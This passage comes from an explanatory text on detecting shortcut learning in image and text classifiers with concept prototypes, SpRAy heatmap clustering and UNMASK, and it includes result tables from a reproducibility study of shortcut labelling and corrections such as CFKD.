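The same vectors show how a new prediction differs from the prototype. Suppose the flamingo prototype has contributions of 0.4 from feathers, 0.4 from red and 0.2 from water, and a new image has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The differences are 0, −0.3 and +0.3, so the model relied less on red and more on water than usual. Software can flag predictions that are far from every prototype, so that a person has to review only those. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) extends this approach to models that outline or locate objects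 in images.

Flagging unusual predictions will miss a shortcut that the model uses routinely. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole image. Predictions based on the watermark look normal by this test, so someone has to examine the prototypes too. The unusual predictions for the same class included a cluster of photographs of cats in boxes, where the model used the cat as evidence for "carton".

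The results depend heavily on how the evaluator computes the contributions. Dreyer and colleagues took groups of eight related animal classes, such as cat species, and checked how often held-out predictions were closest to the prototype of the right class, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

| Source of the vectors | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
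| Gradient times input | 56.2 | 66.3 | 50.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, mixed rules | 42.3 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| Guided Backprop | 43.6 | 59.3 | 53.2 |
| Activity of the units (maximum) | 27.5 | 39.5 | 36.1 |

Two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation differ by up to 21 percentage points, so such an analysis is repeatable only if it states which version it used. The test measures how well the vectors separate species. It may be harder to separate two strategies within one class, such as recognising a carton by its shape or by a watermark.

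Position is also a problem for text, because the same word can appear anywhere in it. *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of training texts and propose surface patterns that might act as shortcuts. Each pattern comes with short code that returns true or false for any text, so the whole dataset can be sorted by it. *UNMASK* then uses edited texts to test whether the classifier depends on the pattern.

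### A reproducibility study with rare groups

Several methods for correcting a model need a label on each image stating whether the shortcut is present, but such labels rarely exist. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried to produce them by grouping heatmaps with SpRAy.

They used five image datasets with two classes each. The shortcuts were background brightness in pictures of coloured squares, the opacity of a watermark in photographs of smiling faces, gender in a hair-colour task, the colour cast of a hospital's equipment in breast cancer scans, and the size of ovarian follicles. They made two versions of every dataset except the follicle one, and each version had 1,000 images. In one version, the shortcut matched the class in 98% of images, which left 10 exceptions in each class. In the other, only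 one class had such a rare group.

SpRAy worked well for the squares, where at least 98% of the labels were right in nearly every group. It worked poorly for the watermark, even though it was originally demonstrated on one. One rare group should have had 10 images, but SpRAy put 30 in it, and only 6 of those belonged there. This watermark was harder to find because every image had one and only its opacity varied. The researchers found no usable groups in either version of the hair-colour task.

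Five of the nine dataset versions had labels good enough to test the corrections. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut so that rare groups count as much as common ones. The two middle columns are averages over the four correction methods that need labels.

| Dataset | Before correction | True labels | SpRAy labels | CFKD (no labels needed) |
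|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 | 82.2 | 78.1 | 91.5 |
| Smiling faces, two rare groups | 51.3 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 79.6 |
| Breast cancer scans, one rare group | 75.4 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.6 | 74.2 | 83.9 |

SpRAy's labels helped in all five cases, but by less than two points on the two medical datasets. Their small advantage over true labels in the first row is probably noise, because the researchers chose between versions of each corrected model using only two validation images per rare group.

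Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the model changes its answer, and a teacher decides whether the true class has changed as well. CFKD, which Bender helped invent, had the highest accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on data without the shortcut, but a hospital would need an expert in that role.

The SpRAy results are also better than most users could expect. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps. They tried many settings and knew which shortcut they were looking for. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups.

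Some of the groupings counted as failures may have revealed other shortcuts. SpRAy grouped breast cancer scans that had a black bar across them, and the bar happened to appear in only one class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these groupings as distractions because they needed labels for the planned shortcut, but an auditor might have found them useful. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background, so they couldn't test whether the models used either.

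### Rare strategies and the number of groups

A strategy must appear in more than $k$ heatmaps to form a separate group in the similarity graph. With 1,000 heatmaps, $k$ is about 7. If only five heatmaps show a strategy, each can link to the other four but must take its remaining three links from outside the group, which connects the five to the rest of the graph. A smaller $k$ lowers this minimum but also breaks large groups into fragments. The mixtures of Dreyer and colleagues have a similar weakness, because estimates of a cloud's shape become unstable when the cloud contains few predictions.

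The number of groups is also uncertain when strategies overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data from four bell curves. When the curves were narrow, a clear gap in the eigenvalues indicated four groups, but the gap disappeared when they overlapped considerably, even though the data still came from four curves.

Two-dimensional maps can give a false impression of the number of groups. When Delzer and Bender compared two common ways of drawing these maps, t-SNE and UMAP, UMAP separated the groups more sharply but often broke the largest one into pieces, which a reviewer could mistake for separate strategies. Delzer and Bender recommend looking at several maps together. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) provides tools for this. CoRelAy can run many clusterings side by side, for example with every number of groups from 2 to 19,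 and ViRelAy shows the images, heatmaps and groups in a web browser.

### The reviewer's judgment

A reviewer has to work out what the members of a group have in common. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and averages the heatmaps in each group. An average is easy to read if the same anatomy is in the same place in every scan. In ordinary photographs, averaging would blur features whose position varies between images, so a reviewer should also look at individual images, including some from the edge of the group.

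Delzer and Bender found that readable heatmaps of faces often led to poor groups, while unattractive heatmaps of the squares led to good ones. A reviewer who chooses an explanation method because its heatmaps look good may therefore get worse groups.

The reviewer also decides whether a strategy is a shortcut. Among the ImageNet images of swimming trunks, the two groups that contributed most to the high τ showed ordinary swimming trunks. The third showed men's bare chests, which Anders and colleagues consider a shortcut. A shop that wants to recognise trunks on a hanger would agree, but someone sorting beach photographs might not mind. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about such a strategy even after an edit has shown that the model uses it, so they need to agree first on what the model is for.
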